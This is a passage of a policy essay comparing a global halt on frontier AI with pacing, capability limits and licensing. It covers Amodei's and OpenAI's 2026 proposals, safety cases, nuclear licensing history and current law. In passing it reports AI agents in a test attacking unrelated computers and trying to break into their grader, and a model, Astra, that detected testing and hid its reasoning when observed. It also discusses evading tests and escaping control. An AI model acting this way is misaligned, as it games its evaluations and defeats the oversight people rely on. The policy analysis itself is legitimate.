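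Some people would skip graded rules because they expect a ban to be easier to operate. Krueger's *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* compares two possible agreements between the United States and China. One lets both countries keep developing AI in ways they have agreed are safe. The other dismantles the AI chip supply chain, including the factories. Krueger gives three reasons for thinking the second would be easier to check and enforce.

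- **Monitoring.** If factories keep making chips, a country can divert a few at a time. Suppose a shipment disappears and the United States says it has simply lost it. China has to believe this or treat it as a violation. Inspectors must also know what the remaining chips are doing. A list of permitted models isn't enough, because people can use an existing model to automate AI research, and can break a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts.
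- **Standards.** No set of tests can show that an AI system won't escape control, which is also a difficulty for safety cases. Each country would prefer tests that its own systems pass, and could design systems to fool the other side's tests. Every judgement that the two governments have to negotiate is another point at which the agreement can fail.
- **Violations.** A country with working chips and models can leave the agreement and start using them at once. Training a new model might take months, but adapting an existing one could take days. If neither country had the chips or the factories, a violator would need to rebuild the industry first, which would probably give the other side years to negotiate.

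These reasons support a more drastic halt than the one in MIRI's draft, which would keep large numbers of chips running existing models in monitored data centres. Inspectors would still have to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, and a country that withdrew would still have its chips. Such a halt would avoid most of the dispute over safety standards but keep much of the monitoring problem. Only removing the chips would give the full advantage Krueger describes, and governments would presumably find that hardest to accept.

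In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, Krueger deliberately sets aside the politics of getting a policy adopted. A reader on LessWrong asked why he counted a government's incentive to break an agreement but not its incentive to refuse to sign one. Krueger answered that he imagines a magic wand that gets a policy adopted but can't control how people behave afterwards. The reader replied that someone could then accept everything Krueger had said about enforcement and still prefer regulation.

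A treaty's chance of succeeding is its chance of being adopted multiplied by its chance of working once adopted. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a treaty to stop AI has a 5% chance of adoption and an 80% chance of working once adopted, while a treaty to regulate AI has a 40% chance of adoption and a 20% chance of working. The treaty to stop AI then has a 4% chance of succeeding, and the treaty to regulate it has an 8% chance. Krueger's argument is about how likely each treaty is to work once adopted, while the objection that stopping is too hard is usually about how likely a treaty to stop AI is to be adopted.

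Another critic, who favours mandatory safety cases, thinks regulation would be easier to monitor than a ban. If governments let companies develop AI under strict rules, the work stays with well-known firms that inspectors can visit. A ban might leave it to secret projects and people who ignore the law. This is a fair point about small projects, but it applies less to Krueger's version, which would remove the chips that a secret project needs.

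None of this shows that regulation makes a halt less likely, and Krueger doesn't say that it does. He writes that other forms of regulation "also have their place". But his reasons could support a further worry that if two governments first tried a complicated agreement and it collapsed over a missing shipment, many people might conclude that no AI treaty can work, even a simpler one.

### Which partial measures the critics accept

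Each of these authors accepts at least one measure short of a global halt, except possibly Leahy and Gabe, whose 2023 post endorses none.

| Author | Partial measures accepted | What the author rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A six-month pause, as a small improvement; a moratorium that starts in the United States, if China can see that it isn't a bid for advantage | Telling people that a short pause will solve the problem |
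| Miotti | National bans on superintelligence that commit the country to seek an international one | Pacing as an answer to extinction risk |
| Amadori | A slowdown that the major powers coordinate and monitor | Plans that leave the race in place |
| Krueger | Domestic regulation alongside a stop | Relying on international rules that let powerful AI development continue |
| Leahy and Gabe | None named in 2023 | Scaling policies presented as a reason not to stop |

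Miotti supports the British bill that Alex Sobel introduced, and cites legislation announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar as a sign of momentum in the United States. A ban in one country is a partial slowdown, but it prohibits the same thing there that a global halt would prohibit everywhere, so it doesn't give politicians a milder goal to settle for, as pacing does. A government can achieve pacing while companies continue towards superintelligence.

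National bans still have to deal with the competition that Amadori describes. To address it, Miotti would combine them with agreements between countries, deterrence, and Western states' control over advanced chips. He doesn't want a global regulator. In his September 2026 TIME essay, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, he urges governments to act now and not wait for another warning shot. He had already written that more than 70 British parliamentarians called for the ban within three days of a public warning by Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic.

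A national ban could still become a substitute for a halt. If lawmakers didn't define in measurable terms what it prohibited, each company could claim that its next model fell short of superintelligence. Ministers could also tell voters that they had already banned the dangerous kind of AI.

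## The case for a slower pace without a halt

Some people want AI to keep advancing, but more slowly. For them, a partial slowdown that replaces a halt is a success. The best known is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders have made a related proposal, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for the means to slow AI development later. A halt would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from improving the products they sell, which is a reason to examine their leaders' arguments closely but doesn't make those arguments wrong.

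### Three steps to a slower frontier

Two developments led Amodei to call for a slowdown in September 2026. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) attributes to AI systems helping to build their successors. This was the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. The second was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

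His plan has three steps, which governments and companies needn't take in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access of the kind its employees have. They check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes Sam Altman promising that OpenAI would do the same.
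2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, so they would need a waiver.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, which rise from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement is the third.

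Amodei also wants to keep China behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposals: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures to stop rivals from training models on the outputs of American ones without permission.

Amodei proposes that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He isn't asking for a full pause, although that is the highest level of the third step. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

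### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five principles:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
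- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both their release and their training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The first step of the September plan would become a legal duty.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier.** At set capability thresholds, a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

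The fourth principle is the newest. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's passage on it in full. Amodei describes a range of activities, from using AI to write code that filters training data, which companies already do, to a model building its successor, and that model the next, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks no company should do the latter, and looks for a principled line between the two. He proposes a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

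Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. During the wait, it may still use a new model for safety and security work. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

The thresholds in the fifth principle could slow AI much more than the wait, but they depend on a test of whether safety has kept up. As Business Standard points out, there is no shared method even for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor. The principle could delay development for years or hardly at all, depending on the method regulators chose.

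### Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause

In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and people can build it safely. In his view, the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI couldn't be built safely.

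Only the first reason depends on some countries carrying on while others stop. A verified global halt would bind China too, but it would still delay the benefits, and people who think AI can be built safely would still consider it unnecessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. Mowshowitz presumes Amodei would still object and, if so, wants him to say so openly and argue better for his belief that AI can be built safely.

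If China is Amodei's main objection to a halt, better verification could turn him into a supporter, and the inspectors he wants for pacing could later check compliance with a halt. If his other two reasons are enough on their own, Anthropic would probably oppose a halt even once the systems needed for one were in place. His September plan, whose highest level is a full pause, fits the first reading better, and his November essay fits the second.

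"Infeasible" may also describe present conditions more than permanent ones. Scientific American reported that when Anthropic wrote in June about an option to pause, it loosely modeled the idea on agreements on intermediate-range missiles. The leading laboratories would have needed to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed down.

The New Indian Express finds a tension in asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. It cites a model of a two-player race from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, called "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. To escape this outcome, the laggard has to become more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't achieve that. If the model is right, sharing evidence of dangerous behaviour with China could do more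 for cooperation than export controls. Export controls might still gain time if China couldn't be persuaded.

### OpenAI's limit on how far AI may exceed people

Within hours of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore want to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

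To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to 1 in 5, its perplexity falls to 5, so lower is better.

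OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. And a perplexity score alone doesn't show how far a model exceeds people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

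According to Diario TI, the two proposals differ mainly in who decides. Amodei wants a law that lets public agencies or licensed testers block a model. OpenAI wants the laboratories to agree on standards, but hasn't said where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

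OpenAI's proposal is weaker as regulation, but it is closer to a halt in one respect, because it sets a level at which progress must stop. Amodei's waiting period only limits how quickly one model can help build the next. If every country enforced OpenAI's limit, with inspections, until developers met agreed conditions, the result would be a global halt. OpenAI doesn't propose this and expects the limits to rise. But it writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and supporters of a halt could ask what evidence would make it keep that promise.

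### What the employees' letter asks for

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out in July 2026, before either proposal. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down now. They write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

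Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures on the open letter. By one tally, the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. Amodei and Pachocki both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, later put the total at more than 1,300.

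People with opposite hopes could sign it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development", and that it would be prudent to have the option. A colleague who writes as viemccoy also signed, but he opposes stopping and promised to fight to make sure "we don't pause forever". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

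The letter is therefore a request for readiness, much like MIRI's "off switch". In the earlier illustration, it would raise *r*, the chance that the machinery is ready, and leave open how people would use it. Its signatures show that many employees want the option of slowing down, but not how many want a halt.

Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the letter's admission that society might need to buy time, but thought that in being so broad it understated the danger. He objected in particular to the mention of "security measures", which he thought would make readers believe that ordinary techniques could deal with self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but approved of the ambiguity, because it let people prepare together without first agreeing about the risk.

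### Arguments for slowing down from outside the companies

Some people with no AI company to protect also prefer slowing down to stopping. One proposal, made after the security incidents of 2026, would slow AI development so that as much progress as AI made in 2025 would take five to ten years. Governments would begin the slowdown as soon as they could and maintain it until superintelligence arrived. They wouldn't have to guess the last safe moment to stop, or decide when it was safe to start again.

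Critics reply that governments would still have to choose a safe speed, and that knowing when it is safe to continue is as hard as knowing when it is safe to resume. A stop may also be simpler to write into law and enforce. One critic instead suggests holding capabilities still until scientists broadly agree that they understand the most powerful existing models, then allowing a limited advance before stopping again. If it applied worldwide, each stop would be a halt with a condition for lifting it.

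A slowdown this severe would need many of the same tools as a halt. Its proposer wants hardware that can show whether a chip is training a model or only running one, and inspectors would also need such hardware under MIRI's draft agreement.

Matthew Barnett also argued in the 2023 debate that an indefinite pause might never end. Others added that institutions strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause could make a permanent global tyranny more likely. But a worldwide slowdown would need strong institutions too. A domestic law like Amodei's would need far weaker ones, though it couldn't restrain developers in China.

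The objection that progress might jump after a pause, because chips would have kept improving, also came up in 2023. One opponent assumed that the computing power that a given sum buys would keep doubling every two and a half years. The same money would then buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. This objection is strong against a pause that leaves chip development alone, but weaker against a halt that also restricts chips. A slowdown that holds models well below what the hardware allows would create a smaller version of the same problem.

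The last argument concerns safety research. Opponents of a pause in 2023 said that researchers learn by testing their methods on real systems, so a pause would leave them studying models that were already fairly safe. One critic said that the theories researchers produced before 2020, when they had no general-purpose models to study, mostly failed. Amodei similarly thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to prevent later dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology.

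Amodei says the situation is now "totally different". He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight and thinks that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. But if researchers have that much to learn from today's models, they could also learn it during a pause. This argument favours a slowdown over a pause only if researchers will soon need more capable models, perhaps because lessons from current ones won't carry over to superintelligence. Supporters of a pause answer that governments could lift it if that turned out to be true.

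### How fast AI would still advance

Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026), he says that nothing Amodei proposes "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

Suppose, for example, that a company needs 240 days to build its next model with the help of an old one, and that a new model would double the speed of its research. If the company can use the new model at once, it needs 120 days. If it has to wait 90 days, the old model does 90 of the 240 days' work in that time, and the new model does the rest in 75 days. The total is 165 days, which is 45 more than without the wait but still 75 fewer than with the old model alone. To prevent any acceleration, the agency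 would have to extend the wait to 240 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström made a rougher calculation for Anthropic's 14-day wait. He assumed that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control, and that progress would stop completely during each wait. The company would then gain 84 days. The table also applies his method to the longer waits and compares the results with the example above, in which research continues at half speed.

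| Wait for each model | Time gained over six generations if research stops | Time gained if research continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days |

The initial 60 to 90 days could therefore provide the extra year that Amodei hopes for only if research nearly stopped during each wait, but his proposal allows research to continue with older models. The other principles or a longer wait might add more time.

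Some acceleration is already happening. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Business Standard gives a more cautious account, in which the models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of AI assistance. If that is right, a wait would affect only part of the increase.

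Under managed acceleration, then, each model could still arrive sooner than the one before, after a short wait and a set of tests. Amodei replies that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. He says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait, and his proposed law would let an agency lengthen everyone's. Testers could also block a model. Yoon's objection is convincing against the 60-to-90-day wait, but a strict agency could use the law to slow AI far more.

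Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubt that any agency could use such powers well, because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Amodei has since promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong federal bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic must publicly support or oppose it.

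## Whether licensing builds a power to stop or a right to continue

A company in the United States can currently start training a frontier model without asking anyone's permission. Under licensing, it would need a regulator's approval first. A regulator that can refuse one model has much of what it would need to refuse them all, so licensing could help supporters of a halt. But a licensed company can tell its critics that the government has approved what it is doing.

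### From application to revocation

American bills contain parts of such a system, and licensing in older industries suggests the rest. A licence for frontier training would involve six steps:

1. A trigger determines which projects need a licence. In the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that Mitt Romney introduced with four other senators, it is 10²⁶ operations of training, for models that are general-purpose or built for risky fields such as biology.
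2. The developer applies. It describes the planned training run, the data centre and its security, and usually pays a fee.
3. The developer supplies evidence, probably as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes this from the safety frameworks that companies already publish. A framework is a policy for the whole company, while a safety case assesses one system.
4. The regulator grants the licence, refuses it, or grants it with conditions.
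5. A refused developer appeals. A licensing bill published by the New York State Senate provides for formal hearings. If the developer can carry on training until the appeal ends, a refusal may achieve nothing for months.
6. Inspectors keep watching, and the regulator suspends or revokes the licence if the developer breaks its conditions or the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

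The regulator has to step in early enough. Romney's bill provides for reviews before "deployment", which it defines as giving people outside the developer's custody access to a model. A company could therefore use an unreviewed model for its own research. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that OpenAI hadn't released the models that attacked Hugging Face.

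Licensing the training run itself would close this gap, but the regulator would then have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. One answer is to require two licences, one to start training and another to use the result.

The regulator also needs a rule for models whose safety it can't determine. Suppose auditors examine ten models and find one clearly safe, one clearly dangerous and eight impossible to judge. On these findings, a regulator that requires proof of safety would refuse nine models and come close to halting development, while one that can act only on proof of danger would refuse one and barely slow it.

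### Staff, inspectors and the authority to refuse

Romney's bill would set up a review office in the Commerce Department within 180 days. The office would need experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. It could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules and would borrow staff from other agencies. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a House draft of June 2026 would give $300 million over three years to the Commerce office that already tests models with companies' consent.

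Legal inspection rights would also improve on what companies offer voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as company employees, but Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators haven't received all of it, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would require companies to give a new AI department complete access to their data centres and digital systems, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The department could adjust the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology changed.

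If a licensing agency stopped granting licences, it would create a national moratorium. The agency would already know which companies to inspect, and anyone who trained a model without a licence would already be breaking the law. A court might object, since licensing laws usually require an agency to judge each application on its merits. The agency would have a stronger legal case if the law required it to refuse any application that lacked evidence of safety.

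### Reasons to keep approving

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, can happen without corruption. An agency funded by licence fees needs applicants, and few companies would keep applying for long if it refused them all.

A company with a licence to train a model may spend billions on chips and electricity, which adds to the pressure on officials to approve the finished model for use. Its investors, customers and employees all have reasons to lobby for approval. Officials also face lopsided blame, because a company that is refused permission to sell a safe model can complain loudly, while nobody may notice that a dangerous one was approved until it does harm.

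Established companies may even come to favor licensing, because they can afford testers and lawyers that a start-up can't. They would then defend the system against both people who want no rules and people who want a halt. Romney's bill tries to limit this by stating that new requirements shouldn't bar new entrants. But it also states that American industry should keep its advantage over foreign adversaries, which would make it awkward for an agency to refuse to license the leading American model.

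The plan Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would then end, even if no one had learned to make advanced AI safe, and development could continue subject to the agency's review. How much is allowed would depend on how strictly the agency reviews models and how broadly it interprets the ban. The summary defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so a strict agency could refuse to approve many models.

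### Westover's objections to licensing by safety case

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against the version of licensing that many people in the AI industry now favour. A company would need a convincing safety case before deploying a model. If outside auditors weren't convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

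One of his two main objections would hold even if the auditors never made a mistake. He imagines a magic box that always knows whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Relying on the box alone would still be wrong, he argues, for several reasons:

- A company with poor security can lose a dangerous model, or the recipe for one, to thieves who will use it. This can happen even if the company never deploys the model.
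- A company that waits until the danger is close may not be able to stop in time. Westover compares this to driving at a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.
- Other companies and countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. A company that accepts the cost of slowing down now gives them better evidence. A late, sudden pause may also leave too little time to negotiate an international agreement.
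- Companies would have a reason to keep models private and avoid tests in which the models might misbehave. The public would then know less about what AI can do.

His other main objection is that the magic box doesn't exist. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe if it is capable enough to be dangerous. Part of the difficulty is that some failures are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use, as Joshua Clymer notes in a passage quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10,000 tasks, for example, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. Over ten million tasks, the model would do it about 1,000 times.

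Westover predicts that auditors will therefore rely on confusing, disputed judgements while companies press them to approve their work. The likely result, which he calls safetywashing or regulatory capture, is that "AI companies continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". He also worries, to a lesser degree, that auditors might favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety, or delay development so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

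Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes a release that fits the prediction. Testers found that OpenAI's model Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. It wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. The case is good evidence of the pressure to continue, but no regulator had the power to refuse the release, so it doesn't show that an official with a veto would have given in.

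Defenders of safety cases can reply that methods improve with use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on decades of practice in other dangerous industries and sketches a safety argument about deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Westover also wants people to develop this science, but he doesn't want a slowdown to wait for it. In August his organisation, the AI Futures Project, had called a maximum level of risk, enforced by outside assessors, its best guess at the ideal system. Even then, its *How to pace the US frontier* warned that this would need more preparation and might be hard to do competently. Its example of a limit was a 1% risk to human existence per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would impose a risk of about 11%, so such a licence could permit a great deal of danger even if everyone measured the risk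 correctly.

For the moment, Westover would prefer rules that don't require anyone to judge a model's safety. He suggests one or more of these:

- A company may not use any AI model made in the last six months for AI research and development.
- A company may not use any model made after January 2026 for that work.
- A company may spend little or no computing power on AI research, perhaps 10% of what it spent at the end of 2026, perhaps none.

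An inspector would have to check dates and quantities, which is easier than judging whether a model is secretly hostile. But the inspector would also have to decide what counts as AI research. If an engineer asks a new model to tidy up some code, it may not be obvious whether the code will help train the next model.

Westover wants companies to use the time to study safety and protect themselves against hackers working for governments. Meanwhile, the United States would seek an international ban on AI until there is a science of building it safely. If that failed, he would have the United States sabotage Chinese AI development to gain more time. He therefore supports partial measures as steps toward a halt, but thinks licensing by safety case is the wrong step. His rules would also give companies no safety certificate to show the public, and such certificates are one way a partial measure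 can weaken demand for a halt.

### How the United States licensed nuclear reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to license it. In 1956 the commission allowed a company to start building the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers had said there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. Labour unions sued. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, partly because the company would still need a separate licence to operate the reactor. Justice William Douglas warned in dissent that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side. The commission later granted the operating licence, and part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966.

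Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. The Atomic Energy Commission is the standard example of a captured regulator, and its history supports separating licensing from promotion. According to Congress Docket, a current Senate bill, S. 2938, would put an AI testing programme in the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The department is still responsible for advancing American technology, including AI.

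Something like a halt also began in the years around the split, though Congress hadn't banned new reactors. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975, and none for about three decades after 1978. They cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

People still argue about how far licensing was responsible. Regulators changed safety rules while plants were under construction, which forced companies to redo work and pay interest for longer. But demand for electricity also grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and borrowing became very expensive. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made matters worse, but orders had already collapsed.

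On any of these accounts, utilities stopped applying to build reactors because a new plant no longer looked worth the cost, not because the regulator refused them. Licensing contributed to that cost. This is weak evidence that licensing would have the same effect on AI. A utility that gave up on a reactor could burn coal, while a company that gives up on frontier AI may lose its main business to a rival. If the expected profits are large enough, companies will pay almost any price for a licence. France and Japan also went on building reactors during the American near-halt.

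### What present law can stop

No law in the United States requires a licence to train a frontier model. New York legislators proposed an "advanced artificial intelligence licensing act" (*Assembly Bill A8195*) in their 2023–2024 session, but it never left committee. Legislators have passed several other AI laws, which mostly require disclosure. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes the American ones.

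| Law | What it allows or requires | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2026, the European Commission can demand information, test general-purpose models, fine their providers, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model | Require permission before training; remove a model from markets outside the EU |
| California's SB 53 | The largest developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | Let officials refuse a model |
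| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same duties, from January 2027 | Let officials refuse a model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers will have to hire independent auditors | Make training depend on a licence |

Disclosure laws can produce paperwork that has little effect on a company's decisions. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another that it treats as the real one. Independent audits should make it harder to comply only on paper.

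The most forceful American action of 2026 used export control law, which was written for other purposes. On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a partner company had found a way around Fable's safeguards, although Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. The order barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from accessing the models. Anthropic responded by suspending both models worldwide, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

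The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US lifts* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on future model releases. Neither side said what technical changes it had made.

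So the government could take a leading model off the market without a licensing agency or a new law, which weakens the claim that a power to stop must be built slowly. But the stop soon became a negotiated approval. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, less accountable and less stable than ordinary law. A power that depends on one administration's wishes would be a poor basis for a halt that must last for years.

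### The October draft bill

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report such a risk within 72 hours. AI companies could pay the evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result.

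Commerce could then stop the model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend its development, release or internal use. On this account, the bill would probably have ruled out a repeat of the June order. It would also have put the burden of proof on the government. If Westover is right that tests rarely give strong evidence of danger even when the danger is high, officials would almost never have been able to meet that burden.

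Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and critical incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The June House draft would similarly have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models, in exchange for federal audits every six months.

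Anthropic described its draft as giving the government an "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". Charlie Bullock at first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though he said its rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers were weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House that summer. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Bullock's possible excuse for this weakness, that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse such powers. Anthropic had reason to worry about that after June. Mowshowitz thought the company feared the government enforcing rules against it more than the government being unable to enforce them against everyone.

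Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft, and in November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further. The episode is still good evidence for what licensing's critics fear, because a company that publicly asks for strong rules drafted a test that regulators could seldom use.

### What a refusal would have to look like

A refusal that holds would be better evidence of whether industry has captured the regulator than a long run of approvals, because a strict regulator would also approve safe models. The refusal would have to apply to a leading company's model, survive the appeal, and last until the company had fixed the problem, even if a rival was catching up.

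In nuclear licensing, such refusals seem to have been easier before companies had spent their money. In January 1984, in the first refusal of its kind, a licensing board refused to let the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois operate because it doubted the quality of contractors' work. After more hearings and inspections the board changed its mind, and the plant started up the following year. In 2022 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected Oklo's application for a small reactor because the company hadn't supplied enough information about possible accidents. Oklo had no finished reactor to defend, and the refusal held, although the company was free to apply again. An AI regulator would therefore have its best chance of saying no before a training run starts, when it would also know least about the model.

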